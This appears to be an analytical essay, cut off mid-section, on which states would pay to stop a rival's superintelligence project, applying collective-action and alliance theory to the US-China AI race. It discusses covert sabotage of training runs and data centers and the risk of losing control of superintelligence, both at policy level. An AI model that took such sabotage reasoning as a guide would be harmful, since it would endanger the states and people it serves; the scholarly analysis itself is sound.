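# Which states would pay to stop a rival's AI project

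## What it means to pay to stop another state's AI project

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China. Much of the worry about this rivalry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that had such a system and kept control of it might be able to wreck another country's power grid at will, locate its missile submarines or shoot down its missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the extreme outcome a "strategic monopoly" on power, in which one state does as it likes with the rest. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) An AI bid is a state's attempt to build AI powerful enough to give it lasting dominance over other states.

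Suppose the intelligence services of a dozen countries conclude that one state's AI project is about a year from succeeding. Most of those countries would be safer if the project stopped. But whichever country stops it, by cutting off its supplies or by breaking into or bombing its data centers, will pay in money, trade and perhaps lives, while the others get the same safety for nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to hope that another will act. Which would act first, and why?

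Any costly act meant to slow or stop another state's AI project counts here as enforcement, from export controls to sabotage and strikes.

### The leading states in late 2026

Only the United States and China are close enough to the front for the question to apply to their AI projects. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, places both far ahead of every other state, with the United States in the lead. The size of that lead depends on the measure used.

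The gap between the United States and China is widest in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes for itself. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of such chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia.

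The lead in AI models is smaller and disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the research firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It puts the Chinese delay at three to six months in September and says it may have since grown to nine. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four.

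Other estimates of the gap are much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 had the top American model ahead by only 2.7% in March and described the gap as "effectively closed". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. The estimates differ partly because the tests do. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. That suggests that Chinese developers train toward the public tests, perhaps without intending to. Some of the 18 points between Fable and Kimi may also come from how the gap was measured,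 since Artificial Analysis had changed its method a few weeks earlier in a way that put the Chinese models further behind. Still, none of these measures puts China ahead, though a lead of a few months may not be large.

If an AI project were close to success today, the United States would most likely be building it, and China would be the strongest state with a reason to stop it. Washington worries more about the reverse case, but China would first have to get around its shortage of chips. In the United States, private companies build AI, and five of them own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. An American "state project" would probably be work by such companies that the government backs, or at least declines to stop.

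A change in official American vocabulary has made this harder to follow. On September 22, 2026, President Trump announced that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", according to Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). An executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" followed later that month, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the new term the meaning that American law already gave to "artificial intelligence". It covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, which would seem to include a service that recommends films.

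This can mislead news readers. In a November 2026 article by the US-funded broadcaster VOA, Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence". Trump was talking about AI at large, which he called "almost completely good", and Ansari about a machine that nobody has built yet, so their positions are less opposed than they sound. In this report, the word has Ansari's sense unless an American official is using it.

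### The means, from cheap to dear

The least expensive way to slow a rival's AI project is to withhold something it needs, which mostly means chips. The United States already does this to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American controls also cover chip components. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

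Withholding chips from China has not kept them all out, however. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power China had. The US government also licenses some H200 sales. It can withhold finished AI as well as chips. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic, which makes the model, responded by switching it off for everyone.

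Economic pressure comes next, through tariffs, sanctions on particular companies, bans on investment or, in the extreme case, an end to most trade. It costs more because it disrupts trade that both sides want to continue. One side may lose more than the other. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in the supply of semiconductors, but such a shock would hurt the United States too.

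Covert sabotage means damaging the project without admitting it. An attacker might corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, or get malicious code into a data center's control systems. Hendrycks and colleagues base their thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on threats of this kind, which great powers use to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. While the sabotage stays secret, the attacker is less likely to face retaliation, since the victim may be unsure whom to punish or may prefer to say nothing.

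Openly attacking data centers and the power stations that supply them, with missiles or aircraft, is an act of war. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not do so.

This ranking is rough. A total break in trade between the United States and China would surely cost both countries more than a single successful cyberattack, so a government that compared only financial costs might launch a cyberattack without first cutting off trade.

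### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious cost of stopping another state's AI project is the money spent on customs officers, spies, hackers and munitions. A large state can easily afford this for chip controls, and even for an air raid it may be the enforcer's smallest concern.

Lost trade is a bigger cost, and it falls on chip companies and other countries as well as on the government that made the decision. After the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms, data centers elsewhere in Asia had more capacity than they could fill, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Businesses that lose money from a policy their own country did not choose have a motive to get around it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports, and Epoch AI sees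 the gap as a likely sign of chip smuggling.

Retaliation is whatever the target does in return, from counter-sanctions to missile strikes. The enforcer has to guess how severe the retaliation will be, because the target chooses it. The target may also retaliate against somebody else, such as an ally that hosts the enforcer's bases and is easier to reach.

Finally, the enforcer must accept limits on its own AI. A government that threatens to wreck any bid for dominance will struggle to explain why its own laboratories are exempt, and the target may agree to stop only if the enforcer stops too. Some of the arrangements that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for keeping such threats stable, such as letting rivals see into data centers, would bind the enforcer as much as the target. A mild limit of this kind already exists, at least verbally. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in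 November that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

Nobody knows how to measure what a state would give up by accepting anything stricter. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would pass them if they slowed further. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, though policy implied that a larger lead was always better. She attributes this more to anxiety than to China's real capabilities, since tests over the past year have repeatedly shown Chinese models behind. If she is right, widening the lead will not make slowing down any easier to accept.

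A country with no frontier AI gives up nothing by agreeing to limits on it. Only the few states that could build superintelligence themselves would be sacrificing something, and they also have the most power to stop another state's project.

### Why each state would rather wait

Economists call something a public good when its provider cannot exclude anyone from the benefit and one user's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Safety from a rival's AI project fits this description fairly well. If China halted a dangerous American project, it could not keep Russia in danger until Russia contributed, and Russia's safety would not reduce China's. A state that benefits without contributing is called a free rider.

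Suppose five states would each lose 10 if a rival's AI project succeeded, and stopping it would cost 30. Together they would save 50, so acting is worthwhile. But a state acting alone would spend 30 to save 10, so none acts and all five lose. An agreement to pay 6 each would solve this if everyone kept to it. However, each state can see that if it stayed out, the other four could pay 7.5 each and still come out ahead. This tempts every state to stay out, and if two or three do, the scheme collapses.

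The textbook version has to be corrected here, because a lighthouse helps every ship, while stopping an AI project helps only the states that would have lost from it. The target loses what it was trying to build. Its friends may lose too, if they expected protection or a share in the gains, and they can help the target hold out. The cost of stopping the project is then not fixed at 30, because the target and its friends are spending money to raise it.

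Which states would benefit from stopping a project depends on what one thinks would go wrong. The newsletter version of the MAIM argument, the Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy*, separates two outcomes. If the builder keeps control of its superintelligence, it endangers its rivals. If it loses control, it endangers every state, which must include the builder and its allies. A government in London or Tokyo that feared only the first outcome might well prefer an American success to an American failure. One that feared the second would want the project stopped as much as Beijing did. In that case the builder would also gain from stopping, and would be refusing because it misjudged the risk. Persuading it might then carry less expense and risk than bombing the project.

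### Four accounts of who pays

Governments sometimes pay for things that benefit others. Four explanations for this lead to different predictions about who would act first against a rival's AI project.

- The state with most at stake pays alone, because its own loss would be larger than the whole bill. Raise one state's loss in the example from 10 to 40 and it will act whatever the other four do. The first mover would be the builder's chief rival: the United States against a Chinese bid, China against an American one.
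- A leading power supplies the restraint, and either carries the cost or makes others share it. This is hegemonic provision. The dominant state moves first and brings a coalition along, some of it reluctantly.
- The states most threatened act first. A danger presses hardest on those closest to it, in distance or in stakes, and a middling country that fears for its survival may strike while a bigger and safer one is still deliberating.
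- States pay for what they gain privately. Enforcement can bring the enforcer something that no free rider gets, such as a market for its own chip makers, military secrets or votes at home. The first mover could then be a state that the bid barely threatens.

A Chinese bid would be a poor test of the first two ideas. The United States is both China's chief rival and the leading power, so American action would fit either account. The two accounts differ more clearly over an American bid. On the largest-stake account, China ought to act, even alone, because it would have the most to lose. On the leading-power account, it is hard to say who would act, because the state that normally organizes the others would be the one they needed to stop.

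## The case that the state with most at stake pays alone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson worked out when one member of a group will buy something that benefits the whole group. In his account, this depends mostly on how much of the benefit goes to any single member, and he uses that share to sort groups into three kinds.

- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it alone.
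- In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members that the others notice when one stops paying. Such a group may or may not get the good, and it needs some coordination to do so.
- In a latent group, there are so many members that no single contribution makes a visible difference. Nobody contributes unless something rewards or punishes members individually.

A group is privileged when one member's own benefit is larger than the whole cost. Suppose that stopping an AI bid costs 100, and that stopping it is worth 150 to state A, 60 to state B, and 10 to each of eight small states. A gains even if it pays the full 100, so it pays and the other nine ride free. A comes out 50 ahead, while B comes out 60 ahead without paying anything. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regrets the moral overtones of the word.

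A will also buy only as much as is worth the cost to A. Suppose that a more thorough operation, one that kept the project from restarting for several years, would cost another 80 and add 40% to everyone's benefit. The ten states together would gain 116 from it, but A would gain only 60, so A chooses the cheaper version. For this reason Olson expects even privileged groups to get less of the good than they would like.

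A privileged group can also fail completely. Olson mentions in a footnote that if several members would each gain enough to pay alone, each may hold back in the mistaken belief that another will pay. He doubts that a group would keep making this mistake forever. But states that fear an AI bid have limited time to stop it, and the group fails if the mistake lasts until the bid succeeds.

### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

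*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this reasoning to defense, which countries can buy in larger or smaller amounts. A country without allies buys defense until one more unit would be worth less to it than it costs. If it gains an ally with an army, some of the ally's strength protects it for free, which has the same effect on it as a rise in income. It will normally spend part of that gain on other things, so its own defense budget falls.

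A reaction curve shows how much a country would spend at each level of spending by its ally, and the ally has one too. Where the two curves cross, neither country wants to change its spending given what the other spends. If one country wants defense far more than the other, the curves never cross, and that country pays for everything.

The paper illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Alone, Big would buy 100 units of defense and Little would buy 30. If both kept buying that much as allies, each would have 130 units. But Big thinks that units beyond the hundredth are worth less than they cost, so it cuts back until the total is 100. Little then has more than three times what it would have bought for itself, so it buys nothing.

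This version leaves out how paying for defense reduces the money a country has for everything else. When Olson and Zeckhauser allow for that, Little usually pays something, but still less than its share. Suppose Big has twice Little's population and income, the two are otherwise alike, and Big is paying for two-thirds of the defense. The total protects both countries. One more unit protects twice as many people in Big, so it is worth twice as much there, but it costs the same in either country. So either Big wants to buy more or Little wants to buy less, and Big's share rises above two-thirds.

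Big could threaten to disarm unless Little pays more. Olson and Zeckhauser think such threats are weak, because Big would lose the most by carrying them out. Little also has more to win from bargaining, since any concession from Big is large compared with Little's budget. State A has the same problem in the AI example. It can threaten to let the bid succeed unless the other nine contribute, but they know A would lose 150 if it did.

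In this model, the "larger" country is the one that puts the higher total value on defense, whether because of wealth, fear of a particular enemy, or something else.

### What NATO members paid in 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the US-led alliance against the Soviet Union. If the model is right, members with larger economies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defense. The 1964 figures below use gross national product (GNP) as the measure of income.

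| Country | GNP, billions of dollars | Defense budget, % of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 |
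| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 |

They ranked the countries by GNP and by percentage spent and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The result was .490. If size made no difference, a result at least that high would come up by chance less than one time in twenty. Data for 1960 gave .635.

Portugal and Turkey spent far more than their size predicts. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a private purpose unrelated to NATO, and Turkey bordered the Soviet Union. Without Portugal, the correlation in the same table is about .73. Without the United States, it is only about .36, too low to pass the same test. Much of the result therefore comes from one huge country that spent a great deal, and the evidence that medium-sized countries paid more than small ones is weaker.

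NATO's shared depots and pipelines are a better test of the mechanism. Members had agreed to split the costs by fixed percentages, so each paid only part of the cost of any addition. The model predicts that large countries will lose their reason to overpay under such a rule. In 1960 the United States had about 63% of the members' combined income and about 74% of their combined military budgets but paid only 37% of these shared costs.

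Olson and Zeckhauser also ask why the European members spent a smaller share of their income on defense than the United States did, even though they were nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone. They accept that a country on the enemy's border may value defense more. But what a country will pay depends on the total value it puts on one more unit, and the American economy was more than six times the size of the German one and about a thousand times the size of Luxembourg's. Once the United States had bought what it wanted for itself, smaller members had little reason to add to it, since even a large sacrifice by one of them would hardly have changed the balance with the Soviet Union. On this view the Europeans were following their interests as sensibly as the Americans, so lecturing them about fairness would achieve little.

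### What later tests found

Plümper and Neumayer (2015) object in *Free-riding in alliances* that the 1966 test can't distinguish free riding from ambition. The United States, unlike Denmark, had military interests all over the world, so it would have spent a larger share of its income on defense than Denmark even without NATO. They also report a later finding that the correlation had fallen to .099 by 1975.

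In their own test, they estimated how strongly growth in each smaller ally's military spending between 1956 and 1988 responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when that was faster. An ally that fully matched either one would score 1, and they count any ally whose two responses add up to less than 1 as a free rider. All but one of the smaller allies were free riders, but the smallest did not free ride more than the mid-sized ones. When they left out Portugal, allies free rode less if they bordered the Soviet bloc or were within 150 miles of it by sea, and more the farther their capital was from Moscow.

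This method would miss free riding by an ally that started with a very low budget and then raised it at the American pace. Still, the claim that the largest member pays and the rest free ride holds up, and that is the claim that matters for a single state stopping an AI bid. The test does not support the finer claim that free riding gets steadily worse as countries get smaller, and nearness to the enemy seems to matter more than Olson and Zeckhauser thought.

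Low spending may also not be free riding at all. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argues that European countries gave up nuclear weapons of their own as part of a Cold War bargain with the United States. If so, they contributed in a way that budget figures don't show. Even weak allies don't always free ride. Elias (2017), in *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, examined 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies were likely to free ride about 45% of the time, and the likelihood depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. Nobody could exclude a state from the safety that follows when a rival's AI project stops, so one would expect more free riding there.

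### When the danger is extreme

Olson and Zeckhauser allow one exception to the rule that large members overpay. In an all-out war, a country may want security so badly that it spends all it can on defense, whatever its allies do. Economists would then call defense a superior good in a strict sense, meaning that the country does not cut its own effort at all when it gets free help. Olson and Zeckhauser's example is Britain between 1941 and 1944, which maintained or even increased its war effort as American help arrived.

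A state seeking dominance through AI might seem to be a common enemy, since other states fear it would dominate them permanently. Some experimental evidence suggests that a common enemy reduces free riding. *Brothers in Arms* (2010) reports that people allied against an outside opponent free rode much less than theory predicts, even when they had no contact with one another. This solidarity could vanish quickly once the opponent was gone. The participants were individuals, not governments.

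However, Britain's situation differed in two ways. Britain was already at war and could see the danger, whereas a government worried about a rival's AI project is acting on a forecast that its own advisers may dispute. Every extra British division also made victory more likely or quicker, but if one act of sabotage can halt an AI project, further effort adds little. The exception fits a long embargo better, because each additional country that joins closes another gap.

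Extreme danger could even make states slower to act. Suppose stopping the bid is worth 60 to state B, and fear raises that to 120. Both A and B would now gain by paying alone, so each has a reason to wait to see whether the other pays first.

### When only the largest effort counts

In the usual theory, the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) describes two other possibilities. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the supply, as when a dike around an island protects people only as well as its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the supply, and smaller ones add nothing.

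Stopping an AI project by sabotage looks like a best-shot good. If ten intelligence services each get halfway into a data center's control systems, the project goes on, but it may stop if just one gets all the way in, making the other nine attempts unnecessary. Chip controls are closer to a weakest-link good, since a single country that lets chips through can undo much of the others' work. One state paying alone is therefore more plausible for sabotage and strikes than for embargoes.

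Hirshleifer concludes that groups fall further short of the amount they want when the good is best-shot. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) reports experiments in which players who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts, free riding most under the best-shot rule.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, think that pure best-shot goods are rare among international problems. They prefer the category of better-shot goods, where the largest effort matters most but smaller ones still help a little, and they put the promotion of nuclear nonproliferation in this class. In one of their examples, a player who does all the work nets 3 while an idle partner nets 7. If the partner makes a small contribution, the first player nets 5 and the partner still nets 7, so the partner neither gains nor loses by helping. An ally that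 passes on intelligence about a data center might be in roughly the partner's position.

The largest-stake account may also fail for best-shot goods if states face different costs. The example assumed that stopping the bid would cost every state 100, and Olson and Zeckhauser assumed equal costs too. But suppose B has agents inside the project and could stop it for 50. B gains 60 from stopping it, so B would also be willing to pay alone, although A has much more at stake. The state that acts could then be the one that can stop the project at the lowest cost.

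### Whether survival is enough of a motive

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They think a state should expect sabotage if even one rival finds its project an unacceptable risk, and that this deterrence needs no long treaty negotiations. In Olson's terms, which they don't use, every superpower gains enough from stopping a rival's project to pay for it alone. If they are right, free riding by smaller countries hardly matters, because a government that fears for its survival will stop the project even without their help.

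This is a strong argument, and I think it is right about the motive. But a large stake doesn't settle what a government will do, because the stake has to be multiplied by uncertain probabilities. Suppose that A would lose 1,000 if the bid succeeded, that it gives the bid a 15% chance of succeeding, and that sabotage costs 100. Stopping the bid for certain is worth 150 to A. But if the sabotage has only an even chance of working, the attempt is worth 75, and A does nothing. Whether sabotage of an equal would work is a separate question, but A has to guess the answer before it acts.

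If the target has nuclear weapons, attacking its data centers might also endanger the attacker's survival, which the attack was meant to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles. They point out that training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, which would help to disguise an attack. This lowers the risk to the attacker, provided that the target doesn't find out.

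The fear of falling behind that is supposed to make a superpower stop its rival could instead make it spend the money on its own AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival. Racing brings the state benefits it doesn't have to share, whereas stopping the rival also helps the other nine states in the example, which pay nothing.

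### If the largest state is the one making the bid

The United States, NATO's largest member, was paying for protection against an outsider, and its allies did not have to restrain it. If the United States were the state making the AI bid, the richest possible payer would be the target and would spend its money resisting.

Without A, the example has only B and the eight small states. Together they would gain 140 from stopping the bid, so paying 100 to stop it would still be worthwhile for the group, but B's gain of 60 isn't enough for it to act alone. The group is no longer privileged but intermediate, which means it might succeed if a few members split the cost. Theorists call the smallest set of members that could profit from doing so a k-group.

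These figures probably understate B's stake, because a state's stake depends on who is making the bid. China would have more to fear from American dominance than from a bid by a weaker state. If B's stake rose to 150 and the cost stayed at 100, B would act alone. But a target as rich as A can defend itself and retaliate, and if that raised the cost to 200, B would hold back again. The largest-stake account therefore predicts that China will act only if its stake grows faster than its costs when the target is the United States.

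Hendrycks and colleagues expect the state with most at stake to pay alone. They argue that if the American government led a project to build superintelligence in a desert compound, satellites could easily spot it, it would be vulnerable to attack, and China would not "sit idle". Building the data centers underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones. If they are right, the cost of stopping the project stays low enough for the second-largest state to pay.

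A less dramatic outcome is possible, as in the Atlantis model. When Big stops buying defense, Little can no longer free-ride and goes back to the 30 units it would have bought alone. By the same logic, an American bid would make China do more than it does today, but only as much as it could afford. Whether that helps depends on the kind of good. If 30 units of effort can delay the American project by several months, China has a reason to pay for the delay alone. If anything short of 100 units leaves the project running, China's 30 are wasted unless others pay for the rest.

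## The case that a leading power provides restraint and makes others contribute

In theory, a leading power can pay part of the cost itself and get other states to pay the rest. The idea comes from economic history. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the slump of the 1930s partly on the lack of any state that would steady the world economy. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes his list of what such a state must do: keep its market fairly open to goods that other countries can't sell elsewhere, lend abroad long-term in bad times, and lend in a panic when private lenders stop. Britain did this before the First World War, but between 1929 and 1931 it no longer could, and the United States, in Kindleberger's words, "would not".

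Hegemonic stability theory grew out of this, and holds that the world economy is most open and stable when one state, the hegemon, is much stronger than the rest. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, explain that Kindleberger's version treats a stable economy as a public good, which only a hegemon has both the power and the motive to provide by itself. So far, the theory applies Olson's idea of a privileged group to a different good.

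In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) focused more on power than on prosperity. He expected trade to be most open under a hegemon, because openness raises a dominant state's income and influence without upsetting its society much, and because such a state can entice or force others to open up. His theory fitted only about half of the six historical periods he examined, and he concluded that domestic politics can stop a state from doing what its power would allow.

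According to *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008), Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that dominant powers build international institutions around their own interests. If so, a leading power would restrain AI in whatever way suited it, perhaps through a rule that preserved its lead.

Gilpin and Krasner also differ from Kindleberger about what states want. Kindleberger holds that every country gains from stability and that only free riding prevents it. Gilpin and Krasner hold that a country may refuse an arrangement that makes it richer if a rival would gain even more and so threaten its security. This matters even more for AI than for trade, because an AI bid would upset the balance between rivals.

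All three writers thought American dominance was fading by the early 1970s and predicted that the world economy would become less open and less stable. According to Webb and Krasner, American output fell from 316% of Soviet output in 1951 to 180% in 1970. Yet trade kept growing faster than output. The American decline also stopped in the early 1970s, so it isn't clear how strong a test this was.

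### Paying for others and making others pay

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version, the leader pays for the public good and lets others enjoy it, while in the coercive version it uses its power to make them contribute.

In the ten-state example, a benevolent A pays the whole 100 and comes out 50 ahead, as before. A coercive A might demand 40 of the 60 that B gains and 6 of the 10 that each small state gains, which leaves 12 for A to pay. B would still be 20 better off than if the bid had succeeded, and each small state 4 better off. But a leader that can collect 6 from each small state may also be able to collect 15, and then the small states would have been better off with no leader and no enforcement.

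A's threat to let the bid succeed would be as weak as Big's threat to disarm, so A needs an unrelated threat, such as closing its market to states that don't pay. Carrying out that threat would also cost A something, but it would benefit every state that wants to stop the bid. In *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, Hausken and Plümper (1996) take from the political scientist Joanne Gowa the point that enforcement itself becomes a public good when an agreement is costly to enforce.

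### When a small group replaces the leader

Snidal objected that both versions assume states can't act collectively without a hegemon. A few states may have enough at stake to provide the good together. In his models, a hegemon's decline can leave the group better off, with the benefits shared more fairly, than when the hegemon was at its strongest.

Suppose the target's threat to retaliate raises the cost of stopping the bid from 100 to 180. A gains only 150, so it no longer acts alone. But A and B together would gain 210, which is 30 more than the cost. They are the k-group in this example, where k is the number of members, here two. No group without A would gain enough to act, since the other nine states gain only 140 between them.

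The deal suits both only if A pays between 120 and 150 and B pays the remaining 30 to 60. Free riding is harder here than in a large group, because B can see that the plan will probably collapse if B drops out. But A could replace B with four of the small states, which would bring the total gain to 190, and B may hope that A will do so. A and B also have to agree on a split, and each would like the other to pay more. Hausken and Plümper show that joint leadership can settle into several stable arrangements, and that the states disagree about which is best. A and B might still be negotiating when the bid succeeds. The deal would give them a combined net gain of only 30, while the eight small states would gain 80 without paying anything.

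Joint leadership has some historical support. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers took over the American role as hegemon in the mid-1970s. But these powers were mostly allies, and they were managing an economy that already worked.

Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989) held that the theory's critics had overstated their case. Some of them had argued that a hegemon would do better by exploiting weaker states than by trading freely with them. According to Stone and colleagues, Gowa replied that concern for its long-run reputation could restrain the hegemon. She also defended the theory's simple assumptions because they represent real obstacles to cooperation. Each state's best move depends on what the others do, and states often know things their partners don't. Small groups have these problems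 too. If A and B agreed to sabotage a data center together, A would have trouble telling whether B's hackers were really trying.

She herself objected that the theory neglects anarchy, the lack of any authority above states. An American company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but a state that slows its AI project in return for a rival's promise has nobody to appeal to if the rival breaks that promise.

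### How much a leader can ask for

Stone and colleagues revisited what a leader can get from others, using a model in which states deal with one another repeatedly. In each round, the largest state names a group of states to produce a shared good and the level of effort every member must make. The same effort produces more when it comes from a larger member. If anyone shirks, the whole group stops producing the good for a set number of rounds. Even the largest state would lose by contributing alone, so the model covers cases where, unlike in Olson's privileged group, no state would provide the good by itself.

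A small state's contribution makes little difference even to itself, so it drops out if the leader demands a lot. The leader therefore has to choose between asking a lot of a few states and asking a little of many. Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of sets of states, varying the leader's size from 0.65 to 1 and keeping the combined size of the other states at 2. When most of the other states were small, the largest leaders demanded an average effort of 2.86 and the smallest demanded 1.80. The states that went along had a combined size of 0.64 under the largest leaders and 0.88 under the smallest. So as a leader declines, more states take part and each does less.

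A leader also has to be willing to bear costs itself. Stone and colleagues compare two American attempts to punish the Soviet Union. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States imposed a grain embargo that was costly at home, and it had some success in persuading other countries to join its sanctions. After Poland suppressed the Solidarity trade union in 1981, the United States was unwilling to do the same. It threatened sanctions against the European subsidiaries of American companies that traded with the Soviet Union, but backed down when the Europeans defied the threat.

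Two parts of this model apply poorly to AI. First, the group punishes a shirker by halting production for a while and then restarting it. If a group suspended an embargo for a year to punish one shirker, the AI bid might succeed in the meantime. Second, chip controls are close to a weakest-link good, so they need both many participants and strict rules, but in the model a leader usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

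However, in the model, every state joins if the leader can easily exclude those that don't contribute. A leader can withhold chips from those states, although it can't withhold protection from a rival's AI bid.

### Two leaders who are each other's main target

In Kindleberger's account, the stabilizer protected the world from economic crashes that no state wanted. A leading power that restrained AI would also have to restrain itself, because the United States and China are the only states near the frontier. Even if China offered to pay the whole cost of policing every other country, the United States would still be in danger if China's own laboratories continued their work.

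Cheating would also do more harm here than ordinary free riding does. When a small NATO member spent too little on its army, the alliance still kept most of its protection. If the United States and China agreed to stop and one of them secretly continued, the other would lose the safety it had stopped for and fall behind as well. Its best response would be to resume its own project, which would end the agreement.

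On the other hand, if the pair had both already given up their own projects, they would be well placed to deal with other states, because they could combine their markets and intelligence services.

### A draft agreement led by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an arrangement might contain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another state would probably catch up in a couple of years.

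Any country could join the agreement, which an Executive Council would govern. The United States and China would be the council's first members. Other states with enough power or leverage over AI could join the council later, but MIRI wants to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent outside monitored data centers. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

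Within the coalition, police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The United States and China would also run their own checks on each other, because neither would fully trust the shared ones. The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that stayed out, and would "disrupt" superintelligence projects there if it had to.

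In Snidal's terms, the plan mixes both kinds of leadership. States that join get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the coalition puts pressure on those that don't. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join, partly because they would come to understand the risks. That seems optimistic, since a country could understand the risks and still prefer to let others make the sacrifices needed to avoid them. Access to infrastructure is probably a better reason to expect countries to join, because the coalition can withhold it.

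They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that companies and investors would lose money. They also accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

MIRI's plan assumes that the two leaders want to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when they would. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause.

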